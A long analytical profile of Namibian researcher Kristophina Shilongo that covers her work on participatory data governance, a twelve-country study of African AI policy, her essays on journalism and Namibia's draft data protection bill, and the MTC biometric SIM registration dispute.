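# Kristophina (Kiito) Shilongo and her work on technology policy in Namibia and Africa

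## Education, career and present work

Kristophina Shilongo, who also writes as Kiito Shilongo, is a Namibian researcher working on technology policy in Africa. She studies how African countries govern data and artificial intelligence (AI), and campaigns for the people the rules will affect to help write them. Since 2023 she has held two fellowships from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser. Her Civic Tech Africa speaker profile, *Kristophina Kiito Shilongo*, lists her areas of expertise as tech policy, data justice and participatory governance.

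Most of her work concerns data governance and participatory governance. Data governance consists of the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use and share data, and who is responsible for harm. It includes data protection laws and the regulators that enforce them, as well as less formal arrangements, such as an agreement between a clinic and a university over patient records. Participatory governance gives the people affected by a decision a part in making it. That part can range from a small one, such as commenting on a ministry's finished draft, to a large one, such as electing a committee with authority over a shared resource. Shilongo wants data governance to become participatory, and she looks for working models outside the technology sector.

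### Education and first jobs

Shilongo has a bachelor's degree in communications from the Namibia University of Science and Technology, in Windhoek, and a master's degree from the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). The Mozilla Foundation and Civic Tech Africa give the subject of her master's as Data and Society, whereas *Kiito Shilongo* on The Org, a website of company staff profiles, gives it as Media and Communications. These are probably the same programme, since the LSE has taught a master's called Media and Communications (Data and Society). Neither Mozilla nor The Org gives a year for either degree.

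The Org is the only source for Shilongo's early working life, and it lists her jobs without dates. The most substantial was at the Bank of Namibia, the country's central bank, where she worked as a digital media practitioner, reworked the bank's social media policies and led public education campaigns. The Org also lists her as a communication assistant in her university's Cooperative Education Unit, as human resource manager at Alternative Energy Systems, and in a marketing and partnerships job at Greenville Solutions 2.0. If the list is right, she came to technology policy from public communication rather than from law or computer science, the more usual routes into the field.

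### Research ICT Africa

She moved into research at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation in Cape Town (ICT stands for "information and communication technology"). It aims to supply African governments and regulators with evidence from their own countries, so that they need not rely on policies designed for other conditions. Research ICT Africa (2024) described this aim in a submission to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation. In the submission, it offered the results of two decades of its research as an alternative to strategies that had failed to reduce digital inequality and what it calls data injustice.

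Shilongo had moved to Mozilla by the time Research ICT Africa prepared that submission. The organisation held an ordinary consultation, in which it wrote the first draft and outsiders responded. It published a discussion paper, asked for comments by email or through a form on its website, and then presented the content at an online seminar for participants from different sectors, with a version of the presentation in French.

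Research ICT Africa runs the Africa Just AI Lab and planned a conference for 2026 on grounding AI governance in justice. Outside AI, it tracks mobile phone prices, measures internet performance, trains regulators in Southern Africa and studies access to reliable information during elections.

Shilongo's title there was most likely Research Associate, as given in *Kristophina Shilongo*, a profile by Connected by Data, an organisation that helps communities press for data to serve their interests. The Org gives the similar title "Associate Researcher" but shows her still holding the post during her Mozilla fellowship, while Connected by Data places it before the fellowship. Connected by Data's account is more specific, and staff directories often leave old jobs open, so she probably left around the time she joined Mozilla in early 2023. No start date is on record. She had published research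 on AI by 2022. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues, 2024), the study of policy in twelve countries, cites a publication from that year, with Shilongo as first author, on the potential harms of AI and a more responsible approach to its adoption.

According to Connected by Data, she worked on several AI projects at Research ICT Africa, focusing particularly on bringing data justice and climate justice into African AI policymaking. Connected by Data does not name the projects. Both concepts widen the range of issues an AI policy has to deal with.

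Data justice concerns fairness in how people are counted, represented and treated through data about them. A conventional privacy law protects people whose personal details a company has misused. It offers less to villagers who can't get a service because no survey covered their village and an automated system has no record of them. It also does little to determine who profits when a company builds a product from a community's data. A policymaker committed to data justice would have to consider who is left out of the data and who benefits from it, as well as leaks and misuse.

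Climate justice is the idea that the burdens of climate change should be shared fairly, since the people who suffer most from it have often done least to cause it. In AI policy, this applies to the electricity and water that data centres consume, and to the places that supply them. It also applies to uses of AI such as flood or drought forecasting, which may serve some regions well and others badly, depending on where the measurements come from. Strategies that treat AI mainly as a source of economic growth can easily overlook both issues.

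### Senior Fellow in Tech Policy, 2023–2024

Shilongo joined Mozilla in January 2023, according to The Org. In a notice early that year, the Mozilla Foundation welcomed her as one of five new Senior Tech Policy Fellows, along with Jasmine McNealy, Tarcizio Silva, Lucy Purdon and Julia Keseru.

According to Mozilla Foundation's *This is a reflection of accomplishments by Mozilla's Senior Fellows in 2023*, the foundation started two senior fellowships in 2022, one in trustworthy AI and one in technology policy, to support people who combined technical knowledge with an interest in laws and ethical norms. The first fellows were still settling in when OpenAI released ChatGPT and public attention to AI rose sharply. Shilongo was the only one of the five fellows who arrived in 2023 with an African project. Among the others, McNealy studied AI in the rural United States, Silva worked on racism and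 AI regulation in Brazil, Purdon on online advertising, and Keseru on technology and the body.

In the shortest description of that project, Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* says she would recommend models of participatory governance to African states for use when they draft, adopt or evaluate AI policies and laws. According to her more detailed Mozilla Foundation profile, she was to make recommendations on national data policies and on implementing the African Union Data Policy Framework, the AU's guidance to member states on governing data. The recommendations would cover partnerships, institutions or infrastructure through which people could make decisions collectively and share the benefits fairly. For models, she looked to wildlife conservation in Namibia, Mozambique and South Africa, where communities already have experience managing shared resources.

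The reasoning behind the project is clearest in the profile by Connected by Data. It starts from the claim that failures in data systems disproportionately harm poor people and communities with a history of exclusion. These people also have the least influence over how such systems are designed. Shilongo therefore wanted frameworks built around communities' needs, with safeguards for their rights, and she proposed to find them by studying how other industries had set up collective governance. She also planned to study unsuccessful attempts. Before copying a scheme, a technology regulator would want to know whether it had left a vulnerable community worse off in practice.

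She also argued that this kind of comparison can build public trust. In her view, policymakers show that they care about the effects of their decisions when they study how earlier arrangements turned out, but not when they write rules on AI merely because there is a demand for them. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a prediction about how the public will react, and Connected by Data reports no evidence for that prediction. People whose government has consulted them and then ignored the result may be unimpressed by a well-researched policy. It is also far from clear how much carries over from one sector to another, which only the conservation research itself could show.

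The Mozilla Foundation reported that during the first year of the fellowship, Shilongo urged African governments to legislate on privacy, data and automated systems sooner rather than later, so that the resulting laws and norms would be African and not imported from the United States or the European Union. She argued, for example, that if the meaning of privacy depends on culture and social setting, "perhaps Africans should take the lead in conveying our definition of data privacy". At the Mozilla Festival, the foundation's annual gathering, she led a session on AI policy and practice in Africa and called for public involvement in policymaking and data governance.

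Shilongo was asking for both speed and participation, which a small ministry may find hard to deliver together. Consultation takes months or years, and a government in a hurry to have its own law has a strong incentive to copy a foreign one. Her position makes sense on the assumption that companies and donors bring their own rules while a country has none.

Her publications from this period include newspaper and magazine articles and the study with Plantinga and colleagues, which lists her affiliation as the Mozilla Foundation, Namibia. She coordinated an open letter to the African Union on AI policymaking, and the Mozilla Foundation published her account of it in August 2024.

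### The 2025 Mozilla fellowship

In 2023 and 2024, Shilongo addressed her recommendations chiefly to governments. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Kristophina Shilongo*, her second fellowship project, in 2025, was intended to help African civil society organisations take part in carrying out the African Union's Data Policy Framework and its Continental AI Strategy, a 2024 plan for developing and governing AI.

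The emphasis on carrying out the policies is important because both documents come from a continental body, while national parliaments pass most of the laws that bind companies and public agencies. A charity or campaign group that had no influence on the continental documents can still influence national laws if it learns of the process in time and can respond to a technical draft. Many small organisations would struggle to do either.

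Mozilla listed three planned outputs. One was research to serve as evidence for data policies and laws in various African countries. Another was a set of public input "nodes" through which civil society could influence policy on AI and data. Mozilla did not specify what form the nodes would take, and they could be anything from a standing network of organisations to a contact point in each country. They were the most ambitious of the three outputs because they would have to outlast a single consultation, and presumably the fellowship as well. Shilongo would also give organisations technical support while consultations were open.

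Shilongo described her plans for the year in *Tech Governance in Africa will Grapple with the Same Old Problems*. Mozilla had asked its fellows for predictions, and hers was that AI policymaking in Africa, long participatory in name, "will actually be participatory". She reasoned that AI raises economic, cultural and political difficulties across many sectors at once, so no single ministry or group of experts has all the knowledge that regulation requires. This is a good argument for wider participation but a weaker reason to expect it, and the essay reads at least as much as an appeal to the African Union as a forecast.

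Shilongo said she cared most about collective data governance, the development of technology in the public interest, and policies informed by feminist thinking on power. Her interest in feminist thinking helps to explain why Tech Policy Press' *Kristophina Shilongo* introduces her as a "researcher and feminist". She also intended to work in the open, and she and colleagues had begun to consider how to design public deliberations on AI. In a deliberation, members of the public typically hear evidence and discuss it among themselves before they make recommendations, which requires more effort from them and the organisers than a call for written comments.

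Shilongo was one of eleven Mozilla fellows in the 2025 group, who came from Africa, Latin America, Europe, Asia and the United States. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders*, each fellow leads a project, shares its results through open resources, conferences and publications, and joins an international group of fellows. In its *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations*, the foundation promised the next group funding, coaching, workshops and access to its network. The 2025 fellows probably had similar support.

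### Other affiliations and her position in 2026

Shilongo's connection with Tech Global Institute is less certain than her other affiliations. The institute is a non-profit that works for fairness towards the Global South in the design and governance of technology. Its founder and executive director, Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, previously headed public policy for Bangladesh at Meta, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The last dated link between Shilongo and the institute is its signature on the 2024 open letter to the African Union. Neither Mozilla nor Connected by Data mentions a post for her there.

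Alongside her research, she curates and writes the newsletter *From The Margin*. The Mozilla Foundation describes it as a reflection on technology, power and justice "from the periphery", meaning the standpoint of people and places far from the centres of the technology industry. Mozilla does not say when the newsletter began.

Shilongo's most recent dated post is her 2025 Mozilla fellowship. The foundation has not given an end date for her term, though it planned to announce its next group of fellows in June 2026. No new appointment for her from 2026 is on record.

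## A study of AI policy in African countries and an essay on journalism

Shilongo's study of AI policy in twelve African countries, written with Plantinga, Mudongo, Umubyeyi, Gastrow and Razzano, appeared in the journal *Data & Policy* in December 2024. Many African governments were drafting national AI strategies and setting up advisory bodies on the assumption that AI is unlike earlier technology and needs its own governing arrangements. Plantinga and colleagues call this assumption "exceptionalism" and warn that a new AI body may duplicate the work of an existing regulator, that officials may become more dependent on consultants, and that a small elite may end up making policy.

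They propose policy learning instead, which means improving policy by studying what existing rules and institutions do well or badly, at home or abroad. For example, a ministry worried about automated lending would first find out what credit law, data protection law and the banking regulator already require, and how well those requirements have worked. It could then write new rules for whatever those requirements don't cover.

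The findings belong to all six authors, but according to the paper, Plantinga and Shilongo devised the study and its method. Plantinga, Umubyeyi and Mudongo carried out the investigation, and everyone except Umubyeyi worked on the first draft. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian funder, funded the work through a grant to Research ICT Africa, Shilongo's former employer.

### How the study worked

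The authors chose ten of the countries because their research partners worked there: Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They added Benin and Egypt to include West and North Africa. They did a desk review of national laws and policies, including drafts, mostly from 2018 to 2023. They searched government websites and legal databases, looked for words related to algorithms, automation and intelligence, and read the relevant passages in context.

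They used the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a voluntary text that UNESCO's 193 member states endorsed in 2021, to choose three areas of policy to examine. The first was AI strategy and the involvement of groups outside government. The second was human dignity and autonomy, which in practice meant the law on automated transactions and decisions. The third was sector-specific regulation in retail, finance, the environment and public administration.

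### What existing rules already cover

The authors found that governments tended to consult a narrow range of groups on AI strategy. National councils or advisory bodies of officials, academics and companies shaped AI policy in Egypt, Mauritius, Kenya and South Africa. Some governments had promised wider consultation, and Rwanda's AI policy mentions "society consultations", but most existing arrangements involved technology and finance organisations with economic or technical goals.

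Malawi had a more open model in a related field. The Digital Malawi Project, which the World Bank finances, posts regular updates on bids and contract awards and lets the public raise complaints. The authors thought Malawi's experience was relevant to joint AI projects because governments often test new technology with private partners under confidential agreements.

The law on automated decisions was more developed. Botswana's 2014 act on electronic transactions recognises contracts between two automated systems. It also attributes a message from an automated system to whoever had the system programmed, unless someone proves that it did not run as programmed. Zambia's Data Protection Act goes further. It bars decisions with legal or similar effects that rest solely on automatic processing, and it requires the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used,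 to let people obtain human intervention and contest the decision. On this wording, if a bank's software rejected a Zambian's loan application, the applicant could ask for a member of staff to look at it.

Plantinga and colleagues point out, however, that provisions of this kind cover only decisions that use personal data. A system that allocates flood relief using satellite images of whole districts would probably fall outside them. A bank might also avoid the rule by having an employee approve each rejection without much thought.

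The most useful precedents within sectors came from organisations that have long relied on mathematical models. Many African banks have procedures for managing the risk that a model is wrong, which they strengthened after the financial crisis. South Africa has a code of practice for models that predict how air pollution spreads. It specifies which models are acceptable and requires enough information for the authorities to make a proper decision. A regulator could impose similar duties on an agency that wanted to use AI to screen benefit claims. The study also mentions Shilongo's own proposal to adapt Namibia's community conservation law to data.

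South African credit bureaus are a less encouraging example. Their industry code, which the country's data regulator approved, describes them as supplying neither credit decisions nor "the basis for a decision on credit". The code does not discuss how automated decisions relate to profiling. An existing law may therefore apply to an AI system on paper while the industry reads it narrowly, and policy learning would have to cover such readings as well as the statute.

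### Recommendations and limits

The authors recommend that governments first invest in basic capabilities for governing data and digital technology, then consider whether and when they need separate AI laws or institutions. They do not reject AI-specific rules, and they concede that it is hard to say how far AI should be treated as a special case. They suggest learning from the Open Government Partnership, an international scheme in which governments work with civil society, and strengthening human rights and inclusion bodies that already deal with discrimination.

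They acknowledge that the sample leans towards southern and eastern Africa and towards documents in English, and that they left out health, where AI policy is an active subject. They also did not examine how governments had implemented the policies or how courts had interpreted the laws, which is the most serious limit on their argument. For instance, they cannot tell whether anyone carried out the recommendations in Rwanda's four-year-old policy on protecting children online. The study is a good guide to which rules exist, but a government thinking of copying one would also need to know whether it works, which the study can't establish.

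### Do African AI strategies fit existing institutions?

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many AI strategies still require more than institutions can deliver. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), a survey across several countries, cites a count in which at least twelve African states had national AI strategies but only three of these had fully developed policy frameworks. Most respondents said their institutions had no AI ethics guidelines.

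Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. They rated every country except Mauritania "substantive" for its detail on institutions, implementation and monitoring, but concluded that the capacity to act on the language on safety is probably lacking. They relied on other researchers' work for that conclusion, because they had assessed what governments wrote and not what regulators could do.

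Budgets provide more direct evidence. Paul Kimumwe, writing for the digital rights organisation CIPESA, found that Kenya's AI strategy was estimated to cost 152 billion Kenyan shillings over five years, but the 2026/27 national budget set aside no money specifically for it. He also found that Rwanda and Ethiopia had divided responsibility for AI among several agencies, which could bring those agencies into conflict.

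Government officials have since reached conclusions close to the study's. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, helped organise a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 for senior officials from twelve African countries. In its account of the meeting, *AI governance in Africa*, the OECD advises governments to check their data protection, consumer and sector laws before drafting AI legislation. It adds that where capacity is limited, enforcing existing rules better may achieve more than creating a new institution.

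Kimumwe disagrees about the remedy and wants countries to work towards AI-specific laws that define the technology clearly. A dedicated law could close gaps like those in the rules on automated decisions. But Kimumwe also reports that many data protection regulators lack secure funding and independence from politicians, and a new AI regulator might well have the same problems. Relying on existing bodies doesn't solve these problems either, and the OECD found that regulators with relevant powers still had limited technical ability to assess AI.

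The problem is not unique to Africa. Several European Union states also struggled to set up the institutions their AI Act requires, according to African Arguments' *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026). Ghana has based its proposed Responsible AI Authority on Singapore's model. Under the approach Plantinga, Shilongo and their co-authors recommend, Ghana would need to ask which features of Singapore's administration make that model work, and whether its own ministries share them.

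### Three tasks for journalists

Shilongo was already troubled by the idea that AI is a special case when she wrote *Journalism* (2023), an essay prompted by a conference in Windhoek on journalism education in Southern Africa. Tech Policy Press published it that October, and DW Akademie, the media development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, republished it. Much of the conference's theme was how newsrooms could use AI. Shilongo said she could not speak adequately to that, and wrote instead about where journalists could press governments to make rules in the public interest.

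One of the three tasks she gave them is to inform people well enough to take part in policymaking. *A Window into AI and Journalism in Africa* (Wright, Barchas-Lichtenstein et al., 2025) reports a survey of 1,012 adults in South Africa in late 2024, in which 27% did not know what generative AI was. Only 39% had heard at least a fair amount about recent developments in AI, compared with more than 60% in Australia, Brazil and the United States. A public consultation on an AI bill would therefore mean little to many people in South Africa.

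Shilongo writes that journalists should also expose harm by technology companies. She mentions reports that companies had exploited Kenyan workers who label data for AI models, and had trained generative AI on copyrighted work. In her view, such stories reduce the imbalance of power between large companies and their users, and help people demand reform of outdated laws.

The remaining task is to challenge "techno-solutionism", the assumption that every social problem has a technological fix. Shilongo thinks AI cannot solve some problems and that some AI systems are making existing injustices worse. She also warns governments against using the excitement over AI as cover for failing to provide schools, health care and welfare. The study of twelve countries makes the related point that attention to AI can draw institutions away from routine data governance.

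### Data protection law and reporting on surveillance

Shilongo supports data protection, which she considers vital for curbing state surveillance. But she warns that journalists could be convicted of data breaches under data protection laws that make no exceptions for them, and that many laws or bills may treat exposing surveillance as an offence. She does not name a specific law or conviction.

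Suppose a reporter obtains a leaked file showing which officials ordered taps on opposition politicians' phones. Because the file contains personal data about the officials, they are "data subjects" under an ordinary data protection law. They may have the right to learn what the reporter holds, to object to its use and sometimes to have it deleted. The reporter may also need a legal basis for holding the file. Rules meant to restrain the state's use of information would then help its officials suppress a story.

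The usual solution is a journalistic exemption, which releases journalists from some of these duties. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, shares Shilongo's concern that people can misuse data protection law to prevent publication of accurate information. Its 2024 report, *Balancing free expression and data protection*, closely examines Kenya, whose 2019 Data Protection Act has such an exemption. The exemption lifts the data protection principles where, among other conditions, the data controller reasonably believes that publication would be in the public interest and that compliance would be incompatible with journalism. ARTICLE 19 found its scope unclear and asked the regulator to define it.

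Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner describes an exemption for journalism in its *Guidance Notes* (2025), but journalists must prove a good deal to use it. They must meet "a very high threshold" of public interest, which includes showing that they need to publish without delay and that there is no less intrusive way to inform the public. They must also keep records of how they met each condition. An investigation of unlawful surveillance would probably qualify, since the guidance specifically recognises reporting that exposes corruption and holds public institutions to account. The exemption still does not remove the duty to register with the regulator, so a freelance reporter investigating the state would have to register with a state agency. Shilongo was right to ask for exceptions, but the Kenyan case suggests that how they are worded and administered matters as much as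 whether they exist.

*Data Protection in the Age of Mass Surveillance*, an article from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) in Windhoek, says Namibia's draft Data Protection Bill had no express exemption when officials and others met to review it in August 2023. Her essay followed two months later.

Recent pressure on journalists in the region has come more visibly from cybercrime and cybersecurity laws. Amnesty International (2026) reported that authorities in East and Southern Africa had used restrictive cybersecurity laws against the media. In Zambia, lawyers have challenged such laws as unconstitutional, and the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Zambian lawyers fight for media freedom as journalists harassed ahead of election* (2026) reports that journalists there face prison and the seizure of their devices. IPPR's *Preventing Overreach* (2026) warns that Namibia's draft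 Cybercrime Bill could criminalise investigative journalism and whistleblowing. An exemption in a data protection act would be little help to a reporter charged under a cybercrime act, so the protection Shilongo wants would have to cover both.

### How African media cover AI

Shilongo hopes that journalists will challenge exaggerated claims about AI, but Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI hype through an African lens* that African news media contribute to the hype. They analysed 724 online news articles from 26 English-speaking African countries and found that the coverage emphasised tools and solutions and prioritised practical uses over the wider effects on society.

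Journalists' own views of AI may be part of the reason. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 109 journalists in 17 African countries in late 2024. Of these, 55% thought AI had a positive effect on keeping the public informed, compared with 36% of journalists in the worldwide sample. Yet 54% of the African journalists said their organisations paid too little attention to reducing the ways AI could harm their work. That question concerned harm to journalism, though, and a reporter who worries about a chatbot's errors in the newsroom may never investigate a government's plan to automate welfare. The sample is small, and 75 of the 109 worked in Nigeria.

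Shilongo was describing what journalists should do, so none of this refutes her. It does mean that, besides protection from prosecution, reporters would need the time and training to question a ministry or company that presents AI as a solution, and editors willing to run the story.

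## Data protection and community representation in Namibia

Namibia has no general data protection law, although Article 13 of its constitution protects privacy. The state has long collected biometric data, which are body measurements that identify a person, such as fingerprints and facial scans. It introduced biometric identity cards in 2005 and used biometric machines to verify voters in the 2014 elections, according to IPPR's *Not fit for purpose* (2022). During her first Mozilla fellowship, Shilongo wrote three pieces about the rules Namibia should adopt: two essays for the Mozilla Foundation, on accountability and on business, and an op-ed in the daily newspaper *The Namibian*.

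### Redress under the 2021 draft bill

The essay on accountability discusses Namibia's draft Data Protection Bill, which is dated 2021 but came out for public comment in October 2022. The bill would set up a regulator, the Data Protection Supervisory Authority, and impose duties on data controllers. Shilongo points out that controllers who break the rules would pay fines to the Authority, but she finds no way for the people or communities they harm to seek legal redress. For example, if a lender leaked its customers' salary details to fraudsters, the regulator would collect the fine and the defrauded customers would receive no compensation.

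She is right about the fines. Under the Ministry of Information and Communication Technology's *Draft Data Protection Bill* (2022), offenders would owe their fines to the Supervisory Authority, and later regulations would set the amounts. But her claim about redress is too broad. Anyone could complain to the Supervisory Authority, which would have to help people write their complaints if they needed it. It could then investigate, summon witnesses, refer the dispute to a mediator or try to secure a settlement. A settlement might well include money, but the controller could refuse to settle, and nothing in the bill's enforcement provisions lets the Supervisory Authority order compensation.

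IPPR had criticised the same omission in November 2022, before Shilongo's fellowship began. It accepted that people might be able to sue under other Namibian law, but wanted the bill itself to let individuals or the regulator bring a civil claim, as South African legislation does. Shilongo is correct on the narrower point that the draft gives people who suffer harm a right to complain but no right to damages.

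The draft also defines a violation in relation to an individual data subject. If a company used anonymous statistics to decide that a whole village was a bad credit risk, the villagers would probably have no grounds for complaint, because the statistics would not identify any of them. Shilongo asks what happens when communities suffer injustice through data, which the draft does not really address.

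### What a Community Data Worker would do

Shilongo proposes that the bill create a Community Data Worker to represent a community's interests. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to learn the rules on data and to recognise when someone is breaking them. The worker would do this for the community, starting by telling people what they need to know about their data and who governs it. People might otherwise assume that a harm was inevitable, especially if a company profited from it. When harm occurred, the worker would take the matter to the authorities, seek redress from the controller or from the developer of an AI system, and report back. The worker would also help the Supervisory Authority monitor how the law was working for data subjects.

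She adapts the idea from J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell University researcher who uses the term "community technology workers". Matias compares them with the community health workers found in many countries, typically local people with some training who advise households and refer them to clinics.

Her Namibian model is the conservancy. Under the Nature Conservation Amendment Act of 1996, residents of an area of communal land can manage its wildlife and share the benefits through an elected committee. According to Shilongo, these committees also inform members of their rights and where they can seek redress, and advocate for them within the conservation system. She values the arrangement because it takes account of how past injustice affects a community's dealings with those in power.

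The worker would also need information. The Access to Information Act, which the National Assembly passed in 2022, compels public and private institutions to release information in the public interest or to protect people's rights. It also provides for a new Information Commissioner to protect the right to information. Shilongo therefore wants the data protection bill to link the commissioner's mandate with the Supervisory Authority's, so that a representative could deal with both on a community's behalf.

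IPPR also wanted the two offices linked, but for a different reason. Both might handle a person's request to see information about themselves, so IPPR asked for provisions in both laws setting out how their mandates would interact. The draft already requires the Supervisory Authority to refer a complaint that belongs with another regulator, but this falls well short of the cooperation Shilongo has in mind.

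In a hypothetical example that is not Shilongo's, a company that runs a rural clinic passes patients' records to an insurer, which then refuses several of them funeral cover. None of them knows why. One mentions the refusal to the Community Data Worker, who has heard the same story from two neighbours. The worker helps the patients ask the clinic what data it holds about them and who has received it, as the draft bill would entitle them to do. The worker also requests the clinic's contract with the insurer under the Access to Information Act, and turns to the Information Commissioner when the clinic refuses.

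The worker then complains to the Supervisory Authority. The insurer may have a defence, because the draft allows insurers to use health data to assess risk if the data subject has not objected. The worker replies that the patients could not object to something nobody had told them about. If the Supervisory Authority agrees, it can seek a settlement in which the insurer reconsiders the applications. The worker explains the outcome at a village meeting and gives the regulator a list of other clinics the company runs.

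The draft bill allows the Supervisory Authority to take no action if the complainant lacks "a sufficient personal interest" in the matter, so it could decline to act on a complaint from a worker who was never a patient. The patients could sign the complaint themselves, but they would lose some of the benefit of having a representative. If the insurer refused to settle, they would still need a lawyer and a basis for suing in other Namibian law. Shilongo's scheme therefore needs at least two additions to the bill: a right for the worker to complain on others' behalf, and a right to compensation.

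### Consent and the MTC dispute

The essay on business deals with a case in which customers had neither a representative nor a data protection law. Namibia made SIM card registration compulsory from 1 January 2023. Mobile Telecommunications Company (MTC), the country's main mobile operator, registered its customers through Verifi, an identity-checking system that captures biometric data. On 13 January, MTC announced that it would require biometric authentication from anyone buying its services. By the end of the month it had registered 966,000 subscribers and had about 1.7 million left to register, according to The Brief's *966k SIM cards registered by MTC, biometric registration to continue* (2023).

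MTC's main reason for Verifi was fraud. Its spokesperson, Tim Ekandjo, argued that online fraud was rising and often involved stolen identities, The Brief reported. He added that Verifi would make managing their profiles more convenient for customers.

Shilongo accepts that a company may act against fraud, but she argues that a customer who cannot realistically refuse has not given meaningful consent. Namibia has few telecommunications providers, so customers who dislike one company's conditions have few alternatives. Losing phone service may also cut them off from digital financial services, which have brought many Namibians into the financial system. She concludes that companies should not be allowed to make biometric checks a condition of an essential service. She also asks who would protect customers from discrimination by the institution holding their data, or from errors made by its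 automated systems.

She also makes a commercial argument: because no law restricted data sharing, a company could sell its customers' data to a foreign firm or partner with one, and the foreign firm could then undercut local competitors that lacked similar data. Large databases are also expensive to run, and she expects customers to bear the cost. She gives no example of such a sale or price rise, so this part of the essay is best read as a warning.

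The Communications Regulatory Authority of Namibia (CRAN) had reached a similar view on consent. After repeated complaints from the public and the media, it announced in *Capturing of Biometric Data During the SIM Card Registration Process* (2023) that operators could no longer require biometric data for SIM registration. Operators needed only a customer's name, address and official identity document, though customers could still volunteer their biometrics. This supports Shilongo's position, because MTC was demanding more than the registration rules required.

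MTC initially refused to drop its biometric requirement. It said it was "in total unison" with CRAN's considerations, according to The Namibian, but the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reported that MTC would still require biometrics from anyone who wanted its services. CRAN threatened enforcement action against operators that forced customers to provide biometrics, without saying what the action would be, Endjala reported in the *Windhoek Observer*. Shilongo wrote her essay during this dispute, so it cannot have prompted the directive.

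The company gave way in late November 2023, when another spokesperson confirmed that customers no longer had to provide biometric data to register SIM cards. Namibian Sun's *MTC biometric info no longer required* also reports that MTC had registered only about 33% of its active SIM cards by the end of September. Operators were due to disconnect unregistered numbers at the end of the year, so MTC had a strong commercial reason to make registration easier, which may have mattered more than CRAN's threat.

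In December, Biometric Update's *New data privacy concerns for Namibia's biometric SIM registration* still described MTC as collecting biometrics. Both reports could be accurate if customers were volunteering the data, as the directive allowed. Some shops may also have been slow to change.

The 2021 draft bill might not have settled the dispute even if it had been in force. It requires consent to be "freely given" and makes the controller prove that it obtained consent, but it does not specify whether consent is free when the alternative is losing phone service. Its section on biometric data is also badly drafted. It lifts the ban on processing for "controllers who have obtained that personal data", without the words "in accordance with the law" that follow in the equivalent South African provision. Read literally, the Namibian version could let a company keep using biometric data merely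 because it already had them.

### Regulation and start-ups

Shilongo considers the interests of small technology companies in her 2023 op-ed *Why Regulations Will Help, Not Harm, Namibia's Tech Ecosystem*. It followed an AI workshop at the Namibia University of Science and Technology that July, where technology founders and civil society groups discussed regulation. Participants acknowledged that new rules might make foreign investors hesitate to expand into Namibia. Shilongo calls this fear valid because many Namibian start-ups lack funding, but she insists that the public interest should not come second to economic interests.

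She argues that everyone, including investors, eventually benefits if someone has to answer for the harm a technology causes. Companies should tell customers what data they collect and why, and should collect only what they need, so that a breach exposes less. Her example is Lefa, a Namibian ride-hailing service that collects only the personal information relevant to its service and invites feedback on safety and privacy. She wants regulation to make such practices compulsory. That could help Lefa compete with international platforms such as inDriver and Yango, which would have to meet the same standard, although Shilongo does not make this argument.

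The op-ed does not show that start-ups would benefit overall. Its evidence on Lefa comes from the company's own operations manager, and it gives no figures on investment or the cost of compliance. The draft bill would let the Supervisory Authority raise levies from data controllers, and a levy that would be minor for MTC could be a serious expense for a new company. The draft gives organisations a year to comply and allows the minister to extend this by up to three years for particular classes of organisation. A longer period for small firms would deal with part of the problem while keeping the protections Shilongo wants.

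Shilongo also wants companies to involve vulnerable groups in design. After Namibia's Supreme Court ruled in favour of recognising same-sex marriages, the dating app Grindr noticed a rise in new profiles in the country. Some people suspected that the profiles were meant to identify and expose gay Namibians. Shilongo suggests that companies could reduce such risks by including queer Namibians in developing products and policies.

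### Does the conservancy model suit data?

The Grindr case also shows how hard it would be to copy the conservancy. A conservancy covers a known area of land, so residents can work out who belongs to it and who may vote for its committee. A dating app's users are scattered, and a register of members could put them in danger. A person may also belong to several groups with an interest in data, such as a clinic's patients and MTC's customers. Shilongo acknowledges that questions of how to define data communities and assign workers to them are "not clear-cut".

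Conservancies can also earn income from tourism and hunting, which helps to pay for staff and gives residents a reason to take part. A village, by contrast, earns nothing from data about it unless the law gives it some claim on the data's value, and the draft bill creates no such collective rights. Shilongo does not explain who would pay a Community Data Worker. A worker paid by a company would have a conflict of interest, and one paid by the Supervisory Authority might find it awkward to criticise that body.

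Scholars also report mixed results from the conservancies. Some have brought jobs and income, while others, with less wildlife or fewer visitors, have earned little. Families living near elephants and predators may lose crops and livestock without receiving a matching share of the proceeds, and a few influential residents can come to dominate a committee. A data committee could fail in the same way if, for example, its members agreed to share a community's health records in return for a benefit that went only to their own families.

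Shilongo planned to use her fellowship to research conservation in three southern African countries, and that research could help explain such problems. Her Mozilla Foundation profile links to her op-ed and her essay on journalism, but not to a study of conservation. The accountability essay describes what conservancy committees aim to do but gives no evidence of how well they do it.

The community health worker is probably the better model for a first attempt. It requires only a trained person whom residents trust and a regulator that will accept complaints from that person, without collective ownership of data or agreement on who belongs to a data community. A trial in a few villages or existing conservancies would be fairly cheap. The model would not help scattered groups such as app users, whom an existing advocacy organisation might represent better.

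### The bill in 2026

As of the latest report, in mid-2026, Namibia still had no data protection act. In August 2025, about 12 years after work on the bill began, the information minister, Emma Theofelus, expected to table it the following month, van der Walt reports in *Data protection bill returns to parliament*. In January 2026 the government promised to fast-track it, according to CGTN (2026). Papers for the 2026/27 budget then recorded that the cabinet committee on legislation had approved the bill and sent it to the justice ministry for further review, according to Kaira in *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament*. In mid-2026, Theofelus said the bill was still being finalised, according to ITWeb's *Namibia pushes cyber security reforms*.

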